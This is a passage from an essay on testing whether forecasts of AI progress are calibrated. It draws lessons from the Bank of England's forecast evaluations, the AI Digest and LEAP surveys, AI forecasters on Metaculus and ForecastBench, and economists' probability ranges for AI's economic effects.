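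Coverage is a little easier to test than the average error. A surprise that pushes one outcome out of its range may leave another inside, so hits are less correlated than errors. If errors follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, hits in 80% ranges have a correlation of only about 0.16, and twenty questions give about as much information about coverage as five independent ones. A calibrated forecaster's coverage would then have a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, so anything from about 60% to nearly 100% would be unremarkable.

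Asking more people does not help either. If hits in the AI Digest survey were related as in this example, its seven outcomes provided as much information as between three and four independent ones, however many people gave ranges. Its 77% coverage is therefore consistent with ranges that are much too narrow or somewhat too wide.

The same arithmetic applies to claims that forecasters are always too cautious about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked back over 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress than there was. These misses may all reflect the same surprise, so they are weaker evidence than misses in separate years would be. If the years were independent and forecasts were as likely to be too high as too low, they would be too low five years in a row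 only 3% of the time.

### A process that changes

More outcomes would eventually show whether forecasts are calibrated if the thing being forecast kept behaving in the same way. Wallis blamed the Bank's wide bands on past errors from before a change in monetary policy, when inflation was more volatile. The width of the Bank's inflation fan almost halved between 1998 and 2005, as calmer years replaced older ones in its ten-year record. Some critics wanted the fan narrower still, but the Bank's economists resisted because they couldn't confidently explain why inflation had become so stable, so they didn't know whether the stability would last.

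Their caution was justified. According to Galbraith and van Norden, the Bank later acknowledged that its forecasts from early 2008 had given little probability to the inflation and growth that followed in the financial crisis. It then widened its growth fan and skewed it downwards. Someone judging the Bank by outcomes up to 2005 would have concluded that its bands were too wide, but in 2008 they proved too narrow.

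AI forecasters may face larger changes than this. Developers adopt new training methods, spending can rise or fall sharply, and AI increasingly contributes to AI research. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that some people earned good reputations when the course of AI depended mainly on technical progress, which they could forecast by extending straight lines on logarithmic charts, but that politics and the economy now matter more, and these methods work badly there. Nardo's example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the AI Futures Project, wrote in 2021. It was largely right about chatbots, AI agents and the size of training runs, but mostly wrong about politics and culture. One scenario is weak evidence, but it is a good reason not to assume that forecasters who are well calibrated on benchmarks will also be well calibrated on regulation.

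The meaning of a measurement can also change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organisation RAND in April 2026, cites a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from MMLU questions 57% of the time, which suggests the model may have seen the questions in training. If leaked questions raised past scores and testers then switch to private questions, forecast errors on the old scores are a poor guide to errors on the new ones.

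Forecasts can influence what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about how many components fit on a computer chip, but chip makers adopted it as a baseline for their plans. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The RAND review points out that optimistic AI forecasts could attract money and talent, while alarming ones could bring regulation. A forecaster might therefore build a good record partly because companies were aiming at the forecasts, and lose it when the companies stopped.

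### Distant outcomes and short questions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can arrive only once, and by any given date it either has or has not arrived. Nobody has a record of predicting it correctly, which the review calls the absence of resolved forecasts. A study of 95 older predictions found that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

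Even for quantities that people can measure repeatedly, long forecasts produce evidence slowly. Scoring ten ten-year forecasts that don't overlap takes a century. Researchers therefore judge forecasters on short-term questions and hope that the skill carries over to longer ones. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, calls superforecasters an imperfect fit for long-term questions. The RAND review warns that people who are calibrated on a precise question about next year's benchmark score may be badly calibrated on when AI will match human intelligence.

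The Bank's record shows how much calibration can vary with the horizon, even when the same committee forecasts the same variable. Wallis's earlier *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts* found the Bank's inflation bands well calibrated for the current quarter but less so a year ahead, because the fan widened too quickly. For growth, the Bank's economists found that the bands for the next few quarters were too narrow, mainly because statisticians later revised the growth figures, while the bands two years ahead looked too wide. Widening the two-year bands because the short-term ones were too narrow would have made them worse.

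Forecasts can also stay calibrated at longer horizons while losing their value. Galbraith and van Norden tested how well the Bank's probabilities separated cases in which inflation went above its target from cases in which it didn't. These probabilities were informative up to about a year ahead. The probabilities that growth would fall below 2.5% had almost no power to separate the two outcomes beyond one quarter.

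Forecasting habits that work on short-range questions may make long-range forecasts worse. Metaculus instructs its own AI forecasters to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for a question that closes in three months, but the status quo is a poor starting point for a ten-year question about a technology whose time horizons double several times a year.

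The RAND review finds no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers and superforecasters when they forecast AGI. The researchers know the technology but have seldom practised forecasting, while superforecasters are practised forecasters who know less about the technology.

### An experiment with repeatable outcomes

These obstacles would shrink if researchers could run AI progress many times over, as they can with very small models. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting conditions. Partway through training, each model suddenly learned to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the same text. A component that looks back at the preceding word always formed first. Howe used half of the models to measure the usual delay between the two events, about 975 training steps,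 and to set a 90% range 300 steps wide.

The range contained the outcome for all 15 of the other models. Howe then publicly fixed the rule and tested it on new models. Its ranges contained ten out of ten outcomes when the models were wider and the text less repetitive, and nine out of ten with a different artificial language. Howe had set a pass mark of seven out of ten in advance for the first of these tests. This was lenient, since ranges with only 70% coverage would reach it 65% of the time. But the combined result, 34 out of 35, is strong evidence. Calibrated 90% ranges would do at least that well 12% of the time, and ranges with 70% coverage less than once in 10,000.

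Howe then changed the training procedure itself. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, made the delay 2.3 times as long, so the old range would have ended far too early. Under a new proportional rule, the ability appears at about 1.19 times the step at which the component forms. This rule fitted every variation and covered all five models in another test. In related experiments, warning thresholds fitted to one kind of task failed on another.

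Calibration is possible for some forecasts of AI capabilities, at least when researchers know an early sign of the ability and can repeat the training. But nobody trains the largest models thirty times. Howe also examined five sets of training snapshots from Pythia, a public family of models, but the ability appeared at the same point in all of them, so there was no variation for a forecast to explain. Even in the laboratory, the calibrated range stopped working after a kind of change that AI companies routinely make.

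### Whether AI forecasters help

AI systems can forecast thousands of quantities cheaply and have become very good at ordinary questions. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, a team of the best AI forecasters and a team of ten professional human forecasters answered the same 99 questions. The AI team's average score was 1.25 points below the humans', with a 95% interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by the summer the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance.

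A second comparison, on a test called ForecastBench, supports the same conclusion. The test includes questions from prediction markets and questions generated from public data. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The superforecasters last made forecasts for the test in 2024, so the comparison relies on adjusting for differences in the questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from a company that employs superforecasters, objects that many of the questions are easy to look up and that the AI systems may be copying market prices. *The copier line*, a separate critique, found that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had demonstrably beaten the market prices they saw. This is a fair criticism of the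 test, but it also applies to the human forecasters.

Equal accuracy doesn't establish that an AI system's numerical ranges are calibrated. Qin and Andriushchenko asked 11 language models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions about events between September 2025 and January 2026. No model's ranges contained the true answer 90% of the time. The best result was 79.1%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the worst was 61.5%. This is one of the few cases with enough data for a clear conclusion. Even if the 1,000 questions carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, the best result would be more than three standard errors below 90%.

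The models gave wider ranges when their estimates were less accurate, but not wide enough. Coverage was mostly above 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10, and mostly below 65% when it was above 100,000. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so the latest models may have closed some of the gap. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the AI team outscored the humans on the 21 numerical questions, although Metaculus warns against relying on such a small sample.

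Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI progress a "forecasting anomaly", where methods that work in other fields seem to fail, but notes that some experts doubt there is an anomaly. In the summer, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of the year, and AI did solve one. This example alone proves little, because even when forecasters are calibrated, events they give a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty. If AI systems have learned to forecast from the same trends and commentary as people, they will probably share people's mistakes, so their agreement with human forecasters shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

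### What the remedies can't fix

Asking questions more often is the easiest way to get more evidence. Twelve one-month forecasts a year don't overlap, so they could provide nearly twelve separate tests if each month's surprises are unrelated to the others'. Twelve one-year forecasts made a month apart would overlap and add much less evidence, as the Bank found with its quarterly forecasts. But a record of one-month forecasts mostly shows skill at forecasting a month ahead.

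Varying the topics reduces the correlation between errors. Suppose that twenty questions cover four unrelated subjects, with five questions on each, and that errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a subject and zero between subjects. The twenty are then equivalent to $20/(1 + 4 \times 0.5)$, or nearly seven, independent questions instead of two. But the result describes the forecaster's average calibration across subjects, so good ranges for energy prices and elections could hide bad ones for AI. Experts in the 2022 persuasion tournament did better on AI than on climate technology, which shows that skill can differ a lot between subjects. Within AI, a mixture of questions on chip production, company revenue, new laws and benchmark scores seems a sensible compromise, although fast progress would still affect most of them.

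Replaying a fixed rule over past data, as Farmer and Lafond did for technology costs, gives quicker results. AI systems make it possible to replay judgement too. Qin and Andriushchenko used models whose training data ended before the events being forecast and let them search only news articles published before those events. However, a replay produces more forecasts about the same few years, so it can't add independent outcomes. The person who picks the rule also knows which rules would have worked. And a replay of British inflation forecasts over the calm years before 2008 would have led forecasters to draw narrow bands just before the crisis.

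For distant events, researchers can examine how forecasts change before anyone knows the outcome. If forecasters use new information well, their revisions to a forecast should be unpredictable, because any predictable change should already be in the forecast. The Bank's economists tested this in 2005 and found no predictable pattern when they pooled revisions from all horizons, although the longer-horizon inflation forecasts showed signs of one.

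Revisions to AGI forecasts have often moved in the same direction, toward earlier dates. According to the RAND review, the median date researchers gave for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart, and forecasts on Metaculus went from about 50 years away to about five. This suggests that people reacted too slowly to evidence, especially since each year without AGI should by itself push the expected date a little later. But in 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, and several groups revising together may again be responding to a single surprise. Checking the direction of revisions also reveals little about whether the ranges are wide enough.

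The most direct way to correct ranges that are too narrow is to widen new ones according to past misses. If errors follow a bell curve, 90% ranges that contain 79.1% of outcomes need to be about 1.3 times as wide, and those that contain 61.5% need to be about 1.9 times as wide. For the language models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested, the sample is large enough to justify such a correction, but a single multiplier would make the ranges for small quantities too wide and leave those for very large ones too narrow. If 80% ranges contain only 60% of outcomes on twenty related questions about AI, the shortfall could easily be bad luck, and a forecaster who responded by widening every range by half might be widening ranges that were already wide enough.

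Some widening still seems prudent because people's ranges are often too narrow, as long as the forecaster also publishes the original ranges. But widening a range doesn't correct its centre. And if the record contains no year in which AI progress stopped or suddenly accelerated, a forecaster can't use it to work out how much room to leave for one.

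## Judging forecasts with conditions, disputed outcomes or distant dates

The Bank of England has a long forecasting record, but the size of a miss doesn't show whether it misunderstood the economy or gave its models the wrong assumptions. In August 2021 the Bank forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0% at the end of that year and then fall. Instead, inflation reached 10.8% in the fourth quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast for that quarter. The Bank had also assumed that its own interest rate would rise by 0.45 percentage points, but it rose by 5.15.

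### Separating wrong assumptions from wrong modelling

The Bank makes conditional forecasts, based on the interest rates and energy prices that financial markets expect and on announced government spending. In January 2026 it published a *Forecast Evaluation Report* that tries to separate errors in these assumptions from other errors. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) explains the method.

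Write $f(a)$ for the model's forecast under the assumed paths $a$, $f(x)$ for its forecast under the actual paths $x$, and $y$ for the outcome. The miss then splits into two parts:

$$y - f(a) = \underbrace{\big[f(x) - f(a)\big]}_{\text{wrong assumptions}} + \underbrace{\big[y - f(x)\big]}_{\text{everything else}}$$

Bank staff reconstructed the August 2021 forecast in the Bank's main economic model and fed in what had actually happened to each assumption. These are the results for the fourth quarter of 2022:

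| Source of the miss | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Energy prices | 3.9 |
| Other global prices | 1.9 |
| Weaker pound | 0.4 |
| Remaining assumptions, including interest rates | −0.5 |
| Everything else | 2.5 |
| Total | 8.2 |

Wrong assumptions therefore explain 5.7 of the 8.2 points. But Abiry and colleagues used the latest version of the model, which the Bank had improved after the energy shock. When staff ran the surprise in global export prices through the models of August 2021, it explained only about one point. They attribute roughly two more to those prices feeding into British inflation faster and more fully than the old models allowed. I count those two points as a modelling error, even though the shock came from abroad. To judge a forecast fairly, the evaluator should run the actual paths through the model as it was when the forecast was made.

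In its forecasts from August 2021 onwards, the Bank underestimated inflation two years ahead by nearly two percentage points on average, and the method showed that its assumptions explain little of that error. In several of these forecasts, energy prices even fell faster than the Bank had assumed. The Bank thinks it probably underestimated how far high inflation would push up wages, which then kept inflation high.

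Even a careful split requires some judgement, because the assumptions and the outcome affect each other. The Bank raised interest rates as much as it did because inflation was high, so the interest rate error was not independent of inflation.

### What an AI forecast would assume

Most AI forecasts rest on similar assumptions, but forecasters often leave them unstated. A forecaster could write them so that anyone can check them:

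| Assumption | A version that people could check |
|---|---|
| Computing power | The computing power used to train the largest known model grows three- to fivefold a year |
| Investment | Spending on data centres by five named companies does not fall by more than 20% in any year |
| Regulation | No law in the United States, the European Union or China caps the size of training runs |
| No pause | No leading developer stops training new models for more than three months |

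The thresholds are only illustrations. With a model that links computing power to time horizons, the forecaster could then copy the Bank's method. Suppose the forecaster assumes that computing power will quadruple, or double twice, in a year. In the model, each doubling of computing power adds 0.75 doublings to the time horizon, and better algorithms add one more in total. The horizon should then double 2.5 times, from 27 hours to 153 hours.

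Suppose that computing power only doubles and the horizon reaches 64 hours, a rise of 1.25 doublings. Given the correct computing power, the model would have forecast 1.75 doublings, or 91 hours. The original forecast was too high by 1.25 doublings, of which 0.75 came from the wrong assumption about computing power and 0.5 from something else.

This calculation is less trustworthy for AI than for inflation, because nobody has a well-tested model of how computing power turns into ability. Companies may also have bought less computing power because their models disappointed them. Researchers can rerun a published model such as the AI Futures Model, but they would have to ask an expert at the start for two forecasts, one assuming fast growth in computing power and one assuming slow growth.

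### When a condition fails

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the best time horizon will exceed 100 hours if no developer pauses. A developer then pauses, and the horizon reaches only 60 hours. Nobody can score this forecast directly, because the forecaster didn't say what would happen after a pause. For the same reason, the forecaster would deserve no credit if the horizon had reached 120 hours.

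The usual solution is to score a conditional forecast only if its condition holds, and to cancel it otherwise. Under a proper scoring rule, this rewards honest forecasts as long as forecasters can't influence the condition. But it can leave many forecasts unscored. If a forecast has four independent conditions and each has an 80% chance of holding, all four will hold only 41% of the time. It is therefore better to use a few broad conditions than many narrow ones.

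Forecasters should also give a probability for the condition, which people can score whether or not the condition is met. Someone might give a 90% chance of no pause, a 70% chance of reaching 100 hours if there is no pause, and a 10% chance if there is one. The overall chance of reaching 100 hours is then $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 64\%$. If the forecaster published only the 70%, readers wouldn't know how likely the forecaster thought a pause was.

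A published forecast can also change whether its own conditions hold, for example if it alarms a government into restricting AI training. Central banks face the same problem, since a forecast of high inflation is a reason to raise interest rates. Forecasters can publish one forecast for unchanged policy and another that includes the reaction they expect. They should name in advance the laws or company decisions that would count as a reaction, because otherwise they could attribute any miss to people reacting to the forecast.

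### When the outcome is in dispute

An outcome can be hard to establish even after one year, as the AI Digest survey for 2025 shows. For one question, forecasters gave a median probability of 40% that OpenAI would rate the persuasion risk of any of its models as "High" or above. In April 2025 OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion outside its system of risk ratings, so the organisers had to cancel the question.

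The organisers' decisions also affected how accurate the forecasters appeared. In May, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, expected to leave the question on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons unresolved too, because OpenAI now tracked those risks differently. They later resolved it as "yes", which seems reasonable because OpenAI still had a "High" rating for biological and chemical risks. But the median forecast had been only 30%, so this decision raised the average Brier score on OpenAI's ratings from 0.14, which is good, to 0.26, which is poor.

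Epoch AI later corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%. This moved AI from below the human average to just above it, since the students who had tried the test's tasks completed 72.4% of them. The correction also affected bettors on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, a prediction market that used the survey's result and paid out on the bracket from 70% to 80%.

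Comments on that market show how much was open to dispute. OSWorld's creators had introduced a revised version called OSWorld-Verified. One of Anthropic's models scored 26% to 28% on the original and about 36% on the revision, while an OpenAI system's score fell from 36% to about 31%. Lifland at first wanted to use the original version, or an estimate of the score on it if nobody ran it any more. A trader later concluded that scores on the revised version counted. Traders also discussed whether an agent that explores several options before choosing one gets an unfair number of attempts.

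Other outcomes depended on which tests people had run. The survey asked for the best score on all seven RE-Bench tasks, but the score used to settle the question, 1.13, came from only five. Nobody had published RE-Bench results for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have scored higher. On Cybench, Cotra notes that Anthropic ran only 39 of the 40 tasks and its model solved 32, which gives 82%. With the missing task included, the score would have been 80% or 82.5%, depending on whether the model solved it.

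Selective reporting can bias outcomes in either direction. The best published score may be too low because a company hasn't released its strongest model, or doesn't want to advertise how good its model is at hacking. But companies can also choose a favourable test setup. The survey's organisers refused to count a score of 71.7% for OpenAI's o3 on SWE-bench Verified because the model had been allowed five attempts at each problem. They also missed a score of 45% on Cybench that a US government institute had measured for OpenAI's o1, so the survey listed 35% as the best score so far.

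### Letting a panel decide

When no test can settle a question, researchers can ask a panel of experts what happened, as LEAP plans to do for its question on AGI. LEAP also described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of its panellists would say in 2030 that each description fit best. On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress.

LEAP's researchers first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. As titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, points out, these are different quantities. A footnote described yet another one, the probability that panellists would choose rapid progress. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert also thinks the panel would choose "rapid" with a 90% chance if progress were rapid, and with a 20% chance if it weren't. The chance of a "rapid" verdict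 is then

$$0.23 \times 0.9 + 0.77 \times 0.2 \approx 36\%.$$

The best answer about the share of panellists also depends on the scoring rule. If the expert expects 85% of panellists to choose "rapid" when it is true and 20% when it isn't, the best answer is 35% under squared error and 20% under absolute error. The same belief can therefore lead to answers of 20%, 23%, 35% or 36%. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and nobody knows how many others did.

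The researchers corrected the wording of their report and pointed out that the error did not affect their main findings. They defended the question itself because they could score it in 2030, whereas people might never agree on whether progress had "really" been rapid. titotal's solution, which meets both sides' reasonable concerns, is to ask experts directly for the chance of rapid progress, then ask them separately what the panel will decide.

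A panel's verdict is also weaker if its members are judging their own forecasts. Someone who predicted rapid progress may be quicker to conclude that it happened. Separate judges who don't know what each person forecast would be safer.

### What the rule has to fix

A good resolution rule would have prevented many of these disputes. Before anyone makes a forecast, it should state:

- which edition of the test counts, and what happens if someone runs only some of the tasks;
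- who may run the test, how many attempts a model gets, and how much it may spend;
- whether unreleased models count, and whether the deadline applies to the model's existence or to the publication of its score;
- which source will replace one that disappears, and when to cancel the question instead;
- how to treat results beyond what the test can measure;
- who decides, and when the decision becomes final.

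The top of Cotra's range for time horizons at the end of 2026 was too long for METR to measure accurately. A scorer could treat every result too long to measure accurately as "above the limit", but has to state that rule in advance.

Forecasters can fix a final date and still account for later corrections. The Bank compares its forecasts both with the first official figures and with revised ones from up to three years later. Since August 2021, its forecasts of current growth have typically missed the first figures by 0.5 percentage points and the revised ones by 1.4. AI researchers could likewise publish a provisional score in January and a final one a year later.

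### Checking answers against each other

For events decades away, researchers can at least check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent. For example, the chance of AGI by 2050 can't be lower than the chance by 2040. Other checks compare answers to different questions. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, experts gave an average 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would reach level 9 or above on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Electricity is level 8 on that scale and agriculture is level 9. The same panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

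These answers are compatible only if experts see at least a 15% chance that AI will be as important as agriculture without AGI. This figure is approximate because it mixes averages and medians. Such a chance isn't absurd, but LEAP could ask experts about it directly. If they put it at 3%, at least one of their other answers would need to change. Forecasts can pass such consistency checks and still be wrong.

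*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes reciprocal scoring as another way to get early feedback. Forecasters predict what other forecasters will say, and researchers score those predictions. This gives people a reason to think carefully about a question that nobody can settle for decades. But it rewards knowledge of other people's opinions, so it won't expose a mistake that everyone shares.

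### What revisions can reveal

Revisions offer a test that comes closer to measuring skill. If $p_t$ is the probability someone gives today to an event by a fixed date, and $p_{t+1}$ the one they will give next year, then

$$p_t = \mathbb{E}_t[\,p_{t+1}\,].$$

Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold next year.

The Bank tested this by checking whether the five revisions before the last one predicted the last revision before each outcome. They did for growth and unemployment, which suggests that the forecasters were slow to use new information. There was no clear pattern for inflation and wages. Two simple statistical rules for forecasting unemployment also produced predictable revisions, so human reluctance to change a forecast isn't the only possible cause.

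LEAP asked its question about AI's impact by 2040 in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters, 15% (about 40 people) moved up by more than one level and 11% (about 29) moved down by more than one. If everyone had moved independently, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 23% of the time. But they had all seen the same nine months of news, which could have moved many of them in the same direction and made an uneven split more likely.

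Two surveys show only one revision, however many people take part, and one revision isn't enough to reveal a drift. The gap between superforecasters and experts shrank from 0.36 levels in the first survey to 0.17 in the second. If superforecasters keep moving towards the experts in later surveys, they could have improved their forecasts by moving sooner.

### Why a run of revisions isn't proof

The Bank's successive forecasts for inflation in the fourth quarter of 2022 show how misleading a run can be. Abiry and colleagues list the figures from November 2021 onwards:

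| Forecast made in | Inflation forecast for late 2022 |
|---|---|
| August 2021 | 2.6% |
| November 2021 | 3.4% |
| February 2022 | 5.8% |
| May 2022 | 10.2% |
| August 2022 | 13.1% |
| November 2022 | 10.9% |

The Bank raised its forecast four times in a row, but the government then capped household energy prices, and inflation came in below the August forecast. Someone who had concluded from the revisions that the Bank was still reacting too slowly might have forecast 15%, which would have been even further from the outcome.

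Good forecasters can also make long runs of revisions in the same direction when good and bad news differ in size. Suppose that each year there is an 80% chance of mildly encouraging news, which raises a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2040 by five points, and a 20% chance of a serious setback, which lowers it by 20. The average revision is zero, as it should be, but the forecaster still has a 41% chance of revising upwards in all of the next four years.

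Median dates need even more care, because they can move predictably even when the forecaster has made no mistake. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the median date is always about six and a half years away, so each year without AGI makes the median one year later. Researchers should convert dates into probabilities for a fixed year and include the cases in which the event happens. If they look only at the years before it happens, even perfect forecasts will appear to drift.

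FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) collects published timelines from named forecasters and the Metaculus community. Most of these timelines moved earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, many moved later, including those of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, and only Benjamin Todd's moved earlier. Everyone who revised their timeline between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

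This pattern doesn't look like a steady drift, since the direction changed twice. But forecasters mostly moved together, so the chart shows closer to three independent revisions than several dozen. Even three revisions in the same direction would occur by chance one time in four. The forecasters also used somewhat different definitions, and FutureSearch chose people it considers to have the best records. The article's author admits to a feeling about which way the next revision will go, and rightly treats this as a reason to revise now.

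### A regular evaluation report for AI

AI forecasters could adapt much of the Bank's evaluation, which comes with public data and code:

| Part | What the Bank published | What an AI version should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | Past forecasts and the data available at the time | Every forecast as first published, with its quantiles, conditions and resolution rule |
| Outcomes | Results using first and revised figures | Provisional and final outcomes, with reasons for every cancelled or disputed question |
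| Accuracy | Typical errors, compared with simple models and outside forecasters | Coverage and a proper score, compared with a baseline fixed in advance |
| Bias | Average errors before and after the pandemic | Average errors for each kind of question, such as benchmarks and revenue |
| Large misses | The share due to wrong assumptions | The same, plus the share due to changes in measurement |
| Revisions | Tests for predictable changes | The same for distant events, plus checks that related answers agree |
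| Lessons | Changes to the Bank's models | Changes to methods, with the old forecasts left in place |

The Bank evaluated only its central forecasts, not its fan charts, so AI forecasters would have to add their own tests of coverage and sharpness. Where people disagree about an outcome, the report should give the score under each reasonable way of resolving it.

Someone other than the forecasters should settle the outcomes, and the report should appear on a fixed date every year, even if the results are unflattering. The first editions would have too few outcomes to establish calibration. Their most valuable part would be the archive of forecasters' ranges and assumptions, which nobody can reliably reconstruct after the outcome is known.

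## Probability ranges for AI's economic effects

Statistical agencies already measure growth, employment and productivity under published rules, and official forecasters draw fan charts for growth. Someone forecasting AI's effect on the economy therefore doesn't need a new measure or an expert panel to judge the outcome. But the forecaster still has to decide how much to widen the bands for an influence with almost no track record, and to estimate afterwards how much AI contributed to the result.

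### What economists expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists to give probability ranges for the US economy. They put the same questions to 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete. The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than the full group invited, so the researchers weighted their answers by experience and region.

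Everyone read three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people:

- **Slow progress:** AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid progress:** No human freelance programmer, paralegal or customer service agent can outperform AI, and AI can compress years of research into months or days.

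The scenarios describe only abilities, so respondents had to judge for themselves how quickly businesses would use them. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. These were their typical forecasts, with 80% ranges in brackets:

| | Overall | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% (1.0 to 4.0) | 3.3% (1.2 to 5.5) |
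| Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% (0.4 to 5.0) | 3.5% (1.0 to 7.0) |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61.0% (57.3 to 65.0) | 59.3% (54.7 to 62.3) |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% (50.0 to 65.0) | 55.0% (45.5 to 61.0) |

Labour force participation, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The economists also expected rapid progress to raise unemployment in 2030 from 5% to 6%, and the share of wealth held by the richest tenth of households in 2050 from 75% to 80%. AI experts expected much faster growth after rapid progress, at 5.3% a year in the late 2040s.

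The table gives the median of the economists' answers for each quantile, so it leaves out most of their disagreement. Pooling their distributions widens the range for growth in 2025–2029 to between 0.7% and 4.6% overall, and to between 1.2% and 6.4% if progress is rapid. Medians also hide extreme answers. One economist and one superforecaster entered −100% as their 10% quantile for growth in the late 2040s because they saw a serious risk of catastrophe.

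It may seem odd that economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61% chance but expected growth of only 2.5%, barely above the 2.4% of the previous five years. The answers are consistent, though. Their median growth forecasts for 2025–2029 were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate and 3.3% with rapid, and

$$0.39 \times 2.0 + 0.47 \times 2.6 + 0.14 \times 3.3 \approx 2.5.$$

The economists expected modest effects mainly because businesses have taken decades to make full use of earlier technologies such as electricity. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey's charts of past data may also have kept forecasts close to past values.

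Members of the LEAP panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, double the figure in the main survey, but still forecast growth of 2.5%. These answers are consistent with each other, because moving ten percentage points of probability from moderate to rapid progress adds less than 0.1 percentage points to expected growth.

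### Combining the scenarios into one range

The variance splits into the same two parts as in the earlier time horizon example. If scenario $k$ has probability $p_k$, average growth $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, and $\mu$ is the overall average, then

$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\sum_k p_k \sigma_k^2}_{\text{within scenarios}} + \underbrace{\sum_k p_k (\mu_k - \mu)^2}_{\text{between scenarios}}.$$

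Here is an invented forecast of yearly growth:

| Scenario | Probability | Average growth | Standard deviation | Variance within | Variance between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 60% | 2% | 1.0 | 0.600 | 0.216 |
| Moderate | 30% | 3% | 1.5 | 0.675 | 0.048 |
| Rapid | 10% | 5% | 3.0 | 0.900 | 0.576 |
| Total | 100% | 2.6% | 1.7 | 2.175 | 0.840 |

The rapid scenario has only a one-in-ten chance but accounts for about half of the total variance. It has much less effect on the 80% range. If growth follows a bell curve within each scenario, that range runs from 0.8% to 4.6%. Without the rapid scenario, and with the probabilities of the other two scaled up to total 100%, it would run from 0.8% to 4.0%.

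But the chance of growth above 6% rises from 0.8% to 4.4% when the rapid scenario is included. A fan chart whose widest band is 80% would leave out most of what AI adds to the forecast. A chart meant to show AI's possible effects should include a 95% band or state the chance of growth above some high threshold.

### What the economists disagree about

Karger and colleagues used the same formula to find out why forecasts differ. They fitted a distribution to each economist's answers and dropped answers that contradicted one another. They also merged the slow and moderate scenarios, because they had asked for full ranges only overall and for rapid progress. They then split each part of the variance again, into the economists' own uncertainty and the disagreement among them:

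| Source of variance | Growth, 2025–2029 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Karger and colleagues conclude from their figures that economists disagree far more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about whether such AI will arrive. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, saying that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

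The figures support a weaker claim, because disagreement within a scenario includes disagreement about trade wars, immigration and everything else that affects growth. About two thirds of the 16.1% comes from the merged slow and moderate scenario, where AI matters least. The change in disagreement between scenarios is better evidence. The middle half of the economists' growth forecasts ran from 2.2% to 3.0% with moderate progress and from 2.9% to 4.5% with rapid progress. The spread doubled, which suggests that economists disagree substantially about the effects of very capable AI.

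Merging the two slower scenarios also hides disagreement about which of them will happen, but this matters little for growth in 2025–2029. The economists' median forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points, so by a rough calculation the hidden disagreement accounts for about 2% of the total variance.

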